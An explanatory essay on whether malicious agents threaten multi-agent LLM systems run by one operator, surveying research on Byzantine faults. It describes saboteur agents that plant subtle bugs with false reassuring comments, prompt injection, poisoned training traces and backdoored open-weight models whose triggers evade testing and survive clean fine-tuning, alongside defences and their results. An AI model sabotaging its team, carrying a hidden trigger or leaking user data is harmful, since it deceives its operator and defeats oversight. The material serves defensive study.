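# Is a malicious agent a realistic threat when one developer controls every model in a multi-agent system?

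## The objection, and what a single operator controls

In current AI research, a multi-agent system is a group of language models that work on a task together. Each member is an *agent*, a language model with a role, instructions and usually tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It acts over several steps instead of answering once. The agents exchange messages, divide the work and check one another's results. The *operator* is the person or organisation that builds and runs the system.

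Researchers who study the security of multi-agent systems often assume that one agent is malicious, then measure how much it can disrupt the group's work or how well a proposed defence contains it. Critics object that this assumption does not fit the systems people build. In a *single-operator system*, one operator chooses every model, writes every prompt and controls the deployment, and that operator has no reason to include an agent that works against it. The objection is partly right, but how far it holds depends on how an agent could come to work against its operator, which many of the experiments do not specify.

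### A coding team on one downloaded model

In an invented example used throughout, a software company wants agents to handle routine changes to its product. It downloads one *open-weight model* and installs it on its own servers. Anyone may download, run and modify the trained parameters (the weights) of such a model. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) contrasts these models with closed ones, which customers can use only on infrastructure that the provider controls. The company has the weights but not the training procedure, which it would need to reproduce the model.

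It sets up five agents. A planner reads each request and assigns the work. A researcher looks up documentation on the web. A coder writes the change, a tester runs it, and a reviewer decides whether it goes into the product. All five run on the same weights, their shared *backbone model*. Each agent's role comes from its prompt, its tools and the messages it receives.

Each agent acts on a machine only through the agent wrapper, a program around the model. As Rescorla describes it, the wrapper sends the model the prompt and a list of available tools. If the task needs a tool, the model responds with specially structured text that names one. The wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. An agent in the coding team can therefore do harm either through text that another agent relies on or through text that the wrapper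 turns into an action.

The planner is at the hub of the team. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for Australia's Gradient Institute, calls this layout a centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates. The delegates generally do not see the full task, so a bad decision by the planner reaches every agent downstream. A bad tester mainly affects the work that passes through testing.

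A *threat model*, as Rescorla defines it, describes the possible attackers, their capabilities and their objectives. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides this description into position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Suppose an attacker has taken over the tester. Their position is inside the team, where other agents act on the tester's reports. They may know little, if they see only outputs, or a lot, if the model is open-weight and they can practise on their own copy. Their goal might be to get a flawed change into the product, and experiments report the share of attempts that succeed as the *attack success rate*. Their persistence is how long the takeover lasts, from a single job to as long as the company keeps the altered component. The objection is about how the attacker reached that position, which these four headings do not cover.

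### Two claims

The objection is strongest when it is split into a claim about selection and a claim about access.

The selection claim is that an operator who picks and hosts every model would not pick a malicious one. The company can choose a reputable publisher and test the model before using it. Rescorla grants that hosting helps, because the provider of a remote model can change its behaviour at will, even for particular users, whereas a downloaded model is software that the customer can test. The claim is stronger still when all five agents run on one set of weights, because the company could not choose a bad model for the tester alone. The tester differs from the other agents only in its prompt, tools and messages, which the company arranged. Choosing a single model therefore could not produce the standard experimental setup, in which one agent is malicious and the rest are honest.

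According to the access claim, anyone able to plant a malicious agent could do more harm directly. To make the tester malicious, an attacker would have to rewrite its prompt, swap the weights it runs on, or alter the code that carries its messages. Somebody with that access could presumably put the flaw into the product themselves or steal the source code. Working through an agent would be less direct and less reliable, since the agent's output varies from run to run and the reviewer might catch the flaw.

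A similar argument arose earlier in distributed computing. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) studied services that keep copies of one program on several machines. They pointed out that in some earlier designs, an attacker could delay working machines until the group judged them faulty and excluded them, which is generally easier than gaining control of one. They still designed a protocol whose safety withstands a limited number of takeovers as well as the delays. An easier attack is a reason to defend against that attack, but it justifies ignoring the harder one only if the same people can carry out both.

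Because of that condition, the access claim covers attackers who must first get into the company's systems, but hardly applies to a stranger whose web page the researcher agent opens. Even for staff, the claim assumes that a person who can edit a prompt can also change the product. The section on insiders examines that assumption.

The selection claim also has a gap, because careful selection rules out only the agents that the operator knows to be bad when choosing them. A *malicious agent* here is one whose outputs serve an aim opposed to the operator's, whatever the cause. It may have been sound when the company chose it; if an attacker has taken it over since, it is a *compromised agent*. A *faulty agent* produces errors, whether or not anyone intends them. If the tester reports that a failing test has passed, an attacker may have steered it to that answer or it may have misread a log,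 but the planner receives the same false report either way.

### What the operator sets and what it receives

In the coding team, the company controls every model in the sense that it decides which model runs where, but much of what shapes an agent's behaviour comes from other sources.

| | The operator sets | The operator only receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model | which model and version to run, and on which servers | the training data and training history behind the weights |
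| Software | which packages to install | what the makers put into the packaged files |
| Prompts | the role and instructions of each agent | the requests that users and customers write |
| Tools | which tools each agent has, and with what permissions | the web pages, documents and tool results that come back |
| Message routes | which agent may write to which | the content the model generates for each message |
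| Staff | who may change prompts, weights and code | how those people behave |

Almost every choice in the middle column opens the channel listed beside it. When the company gives the researcher a browser, for example, strangers write part of what the researcher reads. The company can close that channel by removing the browser, but then the team has to work from outdated documentation.

Rescorla lists the parties on which an AI deployment may depend: the model provider, the sources of training data, the model's customers, external data and external systems. Misbehaviour by any of them can make the whole system misbehave. When the company hosts the model, it takes over the job of running it but still relies on someone else to have made it. The training data, weights, file formats, repositories and libraries between a model's makers and the running copy make up its *supply chain*.

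Testing reduces this dependence but does not eliminate it. Rescorla judges that a customer cannot practically inspect a model's weights to find out whether somebody designed them to behave maliciously, and that a provider might be able to build a model that behaves normally under test and maliciously in production. Hidden behaviour of this kind, which appears only when a chosen input (the trigger) is present, is called a *backdoor*. This shows that an operator could unknowingly pick a malicious model, but not how often that happens.

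### One organisation or several

Whether the objection applies to a multi-agent system depends on who owns the system. Reid and colleagues define a governed environment as one in which a single organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed. They assume that the agents share infrastructure, are subject to common rules on matters such as access, and operate in a trusted network of authenticated participants. The coding team meets all these conditions.

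*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, in which agents from different organisations cooperate without central oversight. Rival firms might, for example, have their agents plan a supply chain together. Ko and colleagues note that agents within one organisation typically come under a unified trust model. They name MetaGPT and ChatDev, two frameworks whose agents play the roles of a company's staff, as software that assumes a single trust domain. That assumption fails across organisations. A malicious agent is easy to explain there, because another firm's agent may simply pursue that firm's interest. The selection claim doesn't apply to such a system, since nobody selected all the members. For the same reason, the cross-domain case can't serve as the motivation for a paper that tests a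 single-operator team.

The line is less clear than the two definitions suggest, though. One danger that Ko and colleagues list for cross-domain teams is a hidden backdoor in a useful-looking model from an open repository. The software company also took its model from a repository, so although it owns all its agents, it still depends on outsiders for the model they run on.

The Gradient Institute's work gives critics some support. Reid and colleagues leave out adversarial scenarios and concentrate on unreliable models because, they argue, most organisational risk in mid-2025 came from agents that were not capable enough rather than from agents that deceived. That is a reasonable argument about which risks an organisation should examine first. But they also warn that agents which read external data are open to hostile inputs, and that common governance does not eliminate multi-agent risks.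 Standardising on one model, for instance, exposes the whole organisation to any flaw in it. They also assume that participants are authenticated, but with authentication the planner can verify only that a message came from the tester, not that it is true.

### Faults without culprits

Engineers of distributed systems met a version of this dispute decades ago and mostly avoided it. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around a city, whose generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but the traitors "may do anything they wish", including telling one general to attack and another to retreat. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. The term *Byzantine fault* comes from this story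 and means a fault in which a component may behave arbitrarily, for any reason.

The paper uses traitors to reason about faulty hardware. One of its examples is a faulty input unit that puts a marginal signal on a wire, so that some processors read a 0 and others a 1. The processors then hold contradictory reports even though no one lied. A procedure that works whatever the faulty component does will work whether the cause is malice or a bad circuit, so its designers don't need to know which it is. They do have to assume a limit on how many components fail at once, which matters later for estimating risk.

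Research on Byzantine fault tolerance plans for components that act as if they were malicious, whether or not anyone intended them to. The Paper Trail's *Barbara Liskov's Turing Award, and Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2009) attributes many Byzantine failures to programming errors. It also cites an outage at Amazon in which a single flipped bit corrupted a message between servers and took down the S3 storage service for hours. Amazon ran those servers itself and had no motive to include a malicious one. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* lists software bugs and operator mistakes alongside malicious attacks as causes of arbitrary behaviour.

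Research on language-model agents has adopted the vocabulary of Byzantine faults. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, count an agent as Byzantine if it sends its neighbours unreliable information in at least one round. Their definition covers both faulty agents, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, and adversarial agents, which depart from it at will. The other agents cannot tell the two kinds apart. In one of their tests, the faulty agents are two copies of GPT-4o in a group whose stronger members run GPT-5, so an ordinary commercial model is classed with malicious agents only because it is weaker than the rest of the group.

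The cause of a fault sometimes matters, however. Lamport and colleagues distinguish random malfunction from malicious intelligence when they discuss signatures, which a processor uses to prove that a message is its own. Multiplying the message by a secret number is enough to protect against random malfunction, but the designer needs cryptography to protect against an intelligent opponent. They also conclude that tolerating arbitrary faults is inherently resource-intensive, and that the only way to reduce the resources needed is to assume something about which failures can occur.

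The critics' objection rests on a work-saving assumption of this kind, that agents in a single-operator system may err but will not work against the operator. Many builders already assume this. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), existing multi-agent frameworks take no account of Byzantine behaviour, and most treat errors as unintentional hallucinations. The assumption spares the company a good deal of checking if it is true, but if it is false, the company has prepared only for accidental errors and may face an agent that deliberately puts an error where it does most damage and words it so that the reviewer accepts it.

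The older field helps more with stating the problem than with solving it. Castro and Liskov require sound copies of a program to be deterministic, so that they all give the same answer to the same request and a copy that deviates can be detected. Two sound language-model agents may well answer differently. The 2026 survey even calls the classical guarantees inapplicable to networks of such agents, partly for this reason and partly because the number of compromised members can grow while the system runs. Castro and Liskov also assume that machines fail independently, which they say requires measures such as different software, a different root password and a different administrator for each machine when the system is under attack. The agents in the coding team share one set of weights and may well share an administrator. Anything that corrupts the tester's weights also corrupts the reviewer's,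 so the arrangement that made a single malicious agent seem implausible also removes the honest majority that many defences rely on.

### Four routes to a malicious agent

Whether the cost-saving assumption holds for a given system depends on how an agent in it could come to act against the operator. This could happen in four ways, which challenge different parts of the objection.

A model may already be compromised when the company obtains it, with a backdoor in its weights or malicious code in the accompanying files. The company would then be using a malicious model it chose in good faith, and the attacker would not need to break into its systems.

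A sound model may still read hostile text at run time. In *prompt injection*, someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The author of a documentation page could attempt this on the researcher agent, and even a faultless choice of models by the company would not help.

An *insider*, someone with legitimate access to the operator's prompts, weights, code or infrastructure, may change what an agent does. Critics made the access claim with insiders in mind, and it is most likely to hold for them.

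The model may also act against the operator without an attacker's involvement, because of tendencies it acquired in training. In that case, there is no attacker who could have done worse directly, and the selection claim holds only if the company could have recognised the tendency before it chose the model.

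## Experiments that plant a malicious agent

Experiments on malicious agents usually start with the agent already compromised. Researchers build a working team of agents, make one misbehave, and compare the team's results with and without the change. Each method of making the agent misbehave relies on access that a real attacker would have to obtain, so the method matters when judging whether the threat is realistic.

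### Four methods and the access they presuppose

The simplest method is to rewrite the agent's profile, the standing prompt that sets its role. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated procedure for this called AutoTransform. A language model reads the profile to work out the agent's task, lists ways to get the task wrong without other agents noticing, and writes a new profile that keeps the agent's function but adds those errors. To do this to the coding team's tester, an attacker would need permission to edit its prompt. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, states this assumption explicitly. Its attacker can place hostile instructions in an agent's system prompt and knows each agent's role and tools, but not the model's parameters.

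Researchers can also corrupt an agent's messages without changing the agent itself. AutoInject, the other procedure that Huang and colleagues designed, intercepts an agent's messages and has a language model replace some of the lines with wrong ones. By default, it corrupts a fifth of the lines in every message. Prompting an agent to make errors gives much less control over how many errors appear. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines of code, the agents put them in about 1.6% on average.

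In the company's system, an attacker could copy AutoInject only by controlling the software that carries messages between agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, would class this attacker as an infrastructure adversary, who controls a shared component such as the router or the coordinator, rather than a member adversary, who controls one or more of the agents. Somebody who controlled the message software would hardly need a malicious tester, since they could also rewrite the reviewer's verdict.

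Substituting a model that has learned to misbehave takes more work. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, produced such models in two ways. They continued a model's training on wrong and unsafe answers (supervised fine-tuning), or they used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, and inverted the scores so that the worst answers earned the most. They also tried activation steering, which leaves the stored weights as they are and changes the model's internal state while it runs:

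h = h⁺ + αv

Here h⁺ is the normal internal activation, v is a direction the researchers had linked to malicious behaviour, and α sets the strength. To use altered weights, an attacker would have to get them onto the company's servers or lead the company to download them. Steering would require changing the software that runs the model. On the coding team, either change would affect all five agents unless the attacker gave the tester its own copy of the model.

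In the last method, researchers train the attacker for the group it will disrupt. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,000 runs of a group with a disruptive member and used them to train a policy that decides what that member does in each round. An attacker would need control of one agent's output and either a large set of logs or a working copy of the group to practise on.

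All of these methods require access to the company's systems, except the poisoned model that the company downloads itself, so the access claim is strongest here. None of them starts from a stranger's web page. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) names prompt injection as a way for an attacker to sabotage one agent in a team, but its experiment also starts from a rewritten profile.

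### How layout changed the damage in 2025

Huang and colleagues studied how far the damage depends on how a team is organised. They sorted six existing systems into three structures. In the linear systems, MetaGPT (five agents) and Self-collaboration (three agents), work passes down a chain. In the flat systems, Camel (two agents) and SPP (one model playing two to five roles), agents exchange messages as equals. The hierarchical systems, MAD (two debaters and a judge who decides between them) and AgentVerse (four agents), combine one-way reporting with discussion.

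The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Self-collaboration and SPP attempted only the programming problems. Each run had one faulty agent, normally the one that did the main work, such as the coder, and the other agents were not warned about it. The researchers ran every system on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4o, so the scores below come from models that have long been superseded.

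| Structure | Model | No faulty agent | Rewritten profile | Corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | GPT-3.5 | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Linear | GPT-4o | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| Flat | GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| Flat | GPT-4o | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Hierarchical | GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| Hierarchical | GPT-4o | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, performance averaged over both models and both methods fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. The paper's abstract gives these point drops as percentages, but the relative loss can be much larger. The GPT-4o chains with a rewritten profile lost 37 of their 67 points, which is more than half.

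Rewriting an agent's profile did more damage with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, lowering scores by an average of 18.2 points compared with 11.4. Corrupting messages did about the same damage with either model. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of their harmful instructions once other agents asked them to correct the work.

Programming suffered most, with an average drop of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for comparing answers and 4.7 for translation. The position of the faulty agent also mattered. MetaGPT scored 26.8 on programming with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who sets the engineer's task. In AgentVerse, corrupting the solver's messages cut the arithmetic score from 28 to 20. The score fell to 14 when the solver and critic were both faulty, and to 12 when the solver and planner were. These results suggest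 that the coding team's planner is a more valuable target than its tester.

Some injected errors improved the results. When AutoInject corrupted a debater, MAD on GPT-3.5 improved by up to 12.1% at comparing answers. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. An obvious error can prompt another agent to ask for a rewrite that also fixes an earlier mistake. And debaters that run on the same model can get stuck repeating themselves until a large error interrupts the repetition. Visible errors also did less harm. When the researchers raised the share of wrong lines in a corrupted message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems scored higher because the other agents noticed the errors. A saboteur does more damage with a small flaw and a reassuring comment. In one example, agents that had spotted a bug accepted the same code once it included a false comment that the bug had been corrected.

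The researchers also tested two defences. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's profile that lets the agent dispute messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them. On programming with GPT-3.5, the Self-collaboration system scored 76.2 without a malicious agent and 43.3 when its coder was rewritten to be malicious. The Challenger raised the lower score to 70.7, the Inspector raised it to 74.4, and the two together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the 32.9 points lost. The 96.4% figure is widely quoted, but it is the best result for one system on one task. When messages were corrupted instead, the two defences together recovered about 93% of the loss.

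### Later tests, and a checker that can edit

When Huang and colleagues repeated part of the work on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, the advantage of hierarchy was more consistent than the rest of the ranking. With rewritten profiles, hierarchical systems lost 9.2 points, flat ones 37.8 and linear ones 61.9. With corrupted messages, however, flat systems did worst, losing 40.2 points, compared with 35.1 for linear ones.

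The original comparison had only two systems per structure, so it cannot separate the effect of the layout from other differences between the systems. McAllister and colleagues suspected that the chains were weak because no agent downstream could repair the code. They rebuilt MetaGPT's chain on open-weight models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families, in sizes from 0.27 to 27 billion parameters. All the roles in a run shared one copy of the model, as in the coding team. The saboteur was an engineer agent instructed in its profile to insert subtle bugs, such as inverted comparisons and loops that stop one step early. In the original chain, a quality-assurance agent reports on the code but cannot change it. In the modified chain, another agent, the Fixer, receives the report and patches the code.

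Without the Fixer, the malicious engineer did more damage when the model was larger. The smallest Qwen model solved 23% of the 164 programming problems with or without the malicious engineer. At 9 billion parameters, the malicious engineer lowered the share of solved problems by 20.7 percentage points, and at 27 billion by 53.7 points, from 97.6% to 43.9%. With the Fixer, the loss at 27 billion parameters was 0.6 points. The largest Gemma model showed the same pattern less sharply, losing 23.8 points without the Fixer and 2.4 with it. Larger models are better both at planting bugs on request and at finding bugs planted by another copy of themselves.

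This experiment is closer to the critics' case than the 2025 study, because one operator could download and run everything in it. Its limits also matter for the coding team. The programming problems are short, but a flaw in a large product may depend on code the Fixer never sees. The saboteur's instructions were fixed and didn't take the Fixer into account, though an attacker who could edit prompts could probably read the Fixer's prompt too. McAllister and colleagues also left open whether the balance between sabotage and repair holds for models with far more than 27 billion parameters.

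Layouts rank differently under other kinds of fault. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied faults that occur without an attacker, such as messages that arrive late, incomplete or not at all, in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical teams. The flat teams did better mainly because an agent that missed a piece of evidence could get it by another path. A judge who compares several answers can reject a wrong one but cannot use evidence that never arrives. In *ResMAS* (2026), which studied agents that fail at random, resilience also rose with the number of agents and the number of links between them. An operator who chooses a hierarchy because of the 2025 figures may therefore gain protection against a saboteur but lose some against a broken connection.

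Estimates of what malicious agents can do also vary with the task and the definition of success. Kavathekar and colleagues placed hostile instructions in the prompts of four-agent teams working on law, finance, news, education and healthcare. In teams with a central orchestrator, a single agent told to produce wrong or nonsensical output succeeded in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the underlying model. Two agents told to collude succeeded in only 2% to 12%, partly because a case counted only if both carried out their parts. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven agents kept their consensus on school mathematics problems with as many as six malicious members. Agents that can work out the answer themselves presumably have less need to trust their neighbours, but the coding team's planner cannot work out for itself whether a test report is right.

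### A malicious model in a pool of models

Yang, Ding and colleagues widened the question from prompted agents to models with altered weights or activations. They started with five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned for a different field, and added a sixth that was made malicious by prompting, activation steering, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They used ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following.

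The models worked together in four kinds of system, and the damage depended heavily on which.

- In routing, a router sends each question to a single model. Average performance fell by up to 22% with one router and 35% with the other, since no other model checks an answer once the router has picked the malicious one.
- In text exchange, models debate or comment on one another's answers. The largest average falls were 4.8% for debate and 7.1% for feedback.
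- In logit-level collaboration, the system combines the models' scores for each possible next word. Plain averaging showed no overall loss, because each model contributes only a small share.
- In weight merging, the operator fuses several models into one. A method that keeps a model only if it improves the result showed no overall loss, while another lost up to 8.1%.

Only text exchange resembles the coding team, and the largest drops in the study come from arrangements in which the models do not converse. Making a model malicious with a hostile prompt, the usual method in this research, lowered performance by an average of 3.2% in routing and 3.7% in text exchange, while using reinforcement learning lowered it by 12.3% in routing. Performance fell by an average of 7.1% in reasoning and 7.9% in safety. Scores on CocoNot, a safety dataset that tests whether a model declines requests it should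 decline, fell by 22%. Some scores rose, as in the 2025 study. Debate improved from 65.3% to 72.6% on one set of mathematics problems when a model trained on inverted scores joined, although the pool also grew from five models to six.

Yang, Ding and colleagues tested two defences. Either the models voted on which of them looked suspicious, or an outside supervisor scored their first answers and switched off the worst. The tests covered routing and text exchange, against steering and reinforcement learning, the two most damaging kinds of malice. On average, the defences restored performance to 95.31% of its initial level. This figure isn't comparable with the 96.4% for the Challenger and Inspector, which is the share of lost performance recovered. In one routing test on CocoNot, the malicious model reduced the score from 0.568 to 0.368 and a supervisor raised it to 0.541, which is 95% of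 the initial score but a recovery of 86.5% of the loss. Debate with no defence kept about 95% of its initial performance in its worst setting.

### An "insider" that is an agent

In the study by Sun and colleagues, the insider is an agent that takes part in a group discussion as a normal member while working against the group's goal. Although the title suggests a disloyal employee, the experiment doesn't cover how the agent came to be there, so the results don't show how often employees turn on their employers or what they can access.

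In a deliberately simple task, three sound agents have ten rounds to gather at the same whole number between 0 and 20. Each agent runs on GPT-4o, and in each round it sends a short message and moves. Prompts make each sound agent stubborn, suggestible or neutral. One version of the attacker has only a prompt telling it to prevent agreement while seeming cooperative. For the other, the researchers trained a small network on the recorded runs to predict how the sound agents would move, then let the attacker learn by trial and error against those predictions. The trained attacker chooses only its position, and a template supplies its messages.

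Without an attacker, the sound agents agreed in 95% of runs. The prompted attacker lowered this to 86% and the trained one to 83%. Each figure comes from 500 runs, enough to show that an attacker reduces agreement but too few to establish that training made it more effective. But a group of two stubborn agents and one neutral agent agreed more often with the trained attacker (96% of runs) than without an attacker (82%). Sun and colleagues call the results preliminary. The coding team seldom needs all its members to agree, so the study is mainly useful to the company as a sign that an attacker with logs could tune an agent to a particular group.

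### Harm given compromise and the chance of compromise

All of these figures are conditional: they give the loss once an agent is malicious. An operator deciding what to protect needs the expected loss, which has two factors:

expected loss = probability of compromise × loss given compromise

The experimenters set the first factor to 1 when they plant the agent. If the company runs a chain without a Fixer and loses 53.7 points whenever its coder is malicious, the average loss over all jobs is about 0.005 points when that happens in one job out of 10,000, and 5.4 points when it happens in one out of ten. The experiment is compatible with both rates. An attack success rate is conditional in the same way, because it counts successes among attempts that the researchers staged. Yang, Xu and colleagues say of the whole field that a weakness shown in a benchmark does not by itself imply that the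 failure is common in deployed systems.

The second factor also varies with the attacker's route. An employee who edits the coder's prompt and a publisher who poisons the shared weights would do different amounts of damage, so each route needs its own pair of estimates. The benchmarks count wrong answers and weight them equally. An attacker may want only one security hole in the product, and code that contains one still counts as sound if it passes the benchmark's tests. The measured loss may therefore be too low for that kind of attacker.

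A fair test also measures how much the team adds to the danger by trying the same attack on a single agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that would also make sense against a single agent, but only six included that comparison. Huang and colleagues included it, and found that rewriting a lone GPT-3.5 agent's profile cut its score from 48.0 to 21.7, a larger drop than in any of the three team structures on that model. The other agents caught some of the errors, so the malicious member did less harm in a team than alone.

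### What a single operator can take from this

The two best-known studies justify planting a malicious agent with cases that involve several parties, which the critics exclude. Huang and colleagues open with companies that each supply an expert agent to a system with no central control. Yang, Ding and colleagues write about models that different parties have trained. The critics are right to exclude these cases, because neither gives a reason to expect a malicious agent in a system run by one operator.

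The researchers ran their experiments on systems close to the coding team, although their introductions justify the work by pointing to open networks with many owners. Each of Huang's teams ran on a single backbone model, and the main pool in *Among Us* consists of variants of one model. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang, Xu and colleagues audited, 42 kept the membership fixed.

The measurements are therefore useful to the company even though the motive is not, because a false test report does the same damage whatever its cause. The most practical result is that a reviewer should be able to correct the code or have another agent correct it, since a report that nobody acts on gives no protection. Adding this ability reduces accuracy very little. In the tests by McAllister and colleagues, the largest Qwen model solved 97.6% of the problems with a sound engineer whether or not the Fixer was there.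 The company would benefit even if no attacker ever appeared, because the same agent can repair honest mistakes.

However, these defences depend on the rest of the team being sound. The Fixer ran on the same weights as the saboteur and could repair the code because only the engineer's prompt had changed. The result applies to an attacker who takes over one agent through its prompt, and perhaps to one who uses hostile text to mislead it for a single job. It offers no assurance if the shared weights are at fault, unless only one agent meets the trigger for the hidden behaviour. *Among Us* gives an idea of what happens without a sound majority. With five malicious models in the pool, performance fell by 88% on CocoNot and by 59% on mathematics problems.

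## Open-weight models that arrive already compromised

If somebody tampered with the model before the operator downloaded it, every agent on the team runs on the tampered copy. The claim that an operator would not pick a malicious model therefore holds only if the operator can recognise one.

### From training to the company's server

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) describes how developers usually build an agent's model. They start from a base model, often one from a public repository such as Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. They then gather traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task, and fine-tune the model on them.

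Outsiders can tamper with each of these steps. They may publish a base model with hidden behaviour, sell or donate poisoned traces, or put hostile instructions on a web page that a "teacher" agent might read while collecting traces. If the teacher obeys those instructions, the new model learns from its misbehaviour.

Publishers typically release a model's weights at full numerical precision, which takes a lot of memory. Many people instead run smaller copies, which volunteers and other third parties make by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantisation). The dominant format for these copies is GGUF, a single file that holds the weights and the settings needed to use them. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. A company that downloads such a copy is trusting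 its maker as well as the original publisher.

Automated services can also be vulnerable. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article on Hugging Face's security flaws, reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a way to impersonate a bot that converts models to a safer file format. An attacker could have used it to replace other users' models.

Tampered files do harm in two ways that reports often conflate. Some files run a program on the computer that opens them. The program may steal passwords even if nobody asks the model a question, and the company's agents may keep working normally. Other files run no program but change what the model writes. Only this second kind produces a malicious agent in the sense that matters to the critics' objection. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, makes the same distinction.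 It counts two attacks delivered in one file as distinct if one works through the model's obedience to instructions and the other through executable code.

### Triggers, and why ordinary tests miss them

A backdoored model has two ways of behaving, and the trigger selects between them. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Boisvert and colleagues use, with o for what the agent observes, t for the trigger and π for the rule that turns observations into actions:

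π(o) = π_malicious(o) if o contains t, and π_normal(o) otherwise

When the company tries the model on sample tasks, it measures π_normal. If the trigger appears by chance in one job out of 100,000, the probability that none of 1,000 test jobs contains it is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000, or about 99%. An attacker can choose an even rarer trigger and supply it later, for instance on a web page the researcher agent is likely to open.

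Even if a test includes the trigger, the tester might miss the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained agents to send a user's details to an outside server and then finish the requested task. A tester who recorded only whether the agent completed its task would have marked these runs as successes.

Triggers also weaken the argument that a team of five agents running on one shared model could not have a single malicious member. If the trigger is a string that appears only in test logs, only the tester will read it, and the other four agents will behave well despite running on the same compromised weights. This reproduces the arrangement that experimenters set up by hand, but it may not last, because the planner and the reviewer will also read the string if the tester quotes it in its report.

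### Whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues tested backdoored agents on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent passed private information to the attacker's server.

Installing a backdoor took little data. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 clean customer-service samples plus varying numbers of poisoned ones. Forty poisoned samples were too few to install the backdoor. The attack succeeded in 1% of tasks with 80 poisoned samples and in 97% with 100. On WebArena, 454 poisoned samples, about 1% of the training set, gave a 99% success rate. A 32-billion-parameter version was as vulnerable as the 7-billion-parameter one when poisoned samples made up 5% of the data.

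The experiment closest to the coding team starts with a backdoored base model. A company using such a model might hope to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on its own data. The researchers tested this by further training their poisoned models on clean data only. For τ-Bench, they used up to 5,000 samples, a mixture of airline conversations and general examples of tool use. For WebArena, they strongly favored the defender by using a cleaned copy of the same dataset they had poisoned. After thousands of clean samples, the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and in all WebArena tasks. The models also got better at their legitimate work at first, which a company would have seen in its own scores.

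The likely reason is that training corrects a model only where the data show it to be wrong. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they don't correct the model's response to it.

This result may not hold for more lightly poisoned models. The starting models were heavily poisoned, at rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, and a weaker backdoor might fade sooner. In a second experiment, which partly addresses this concern, the researchers took a model poisoned at a rate of 5% and trained it with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. Over three passes, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

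They also tried a detector called Watch the Weights. It compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, finds the main directions in which the weights changed, and raises an alarm when the model's activity lines up unusually closely with those directions. It caught every attack, but it also raised the alarm on 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples of normal activity they used to set up the detector, which did not match the tasks well enough. A company with long records of its own ordinary jobs might get fewer false alarms.

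Fine-tuning can also introduce a backdoor into a model that was sound when it arrived. In their third scenario, Boisvert and colleagues planted hostile text where a teacher agent would read it, then trained a smaller model on the resulting traces. The text misled the smaller model in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks before this training, and in 100% and 92% afterwards. The software company could create this weakness itself by training its coder on records of agents browsing the web, even if every file came from a reputable source.

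### Weights edited after training

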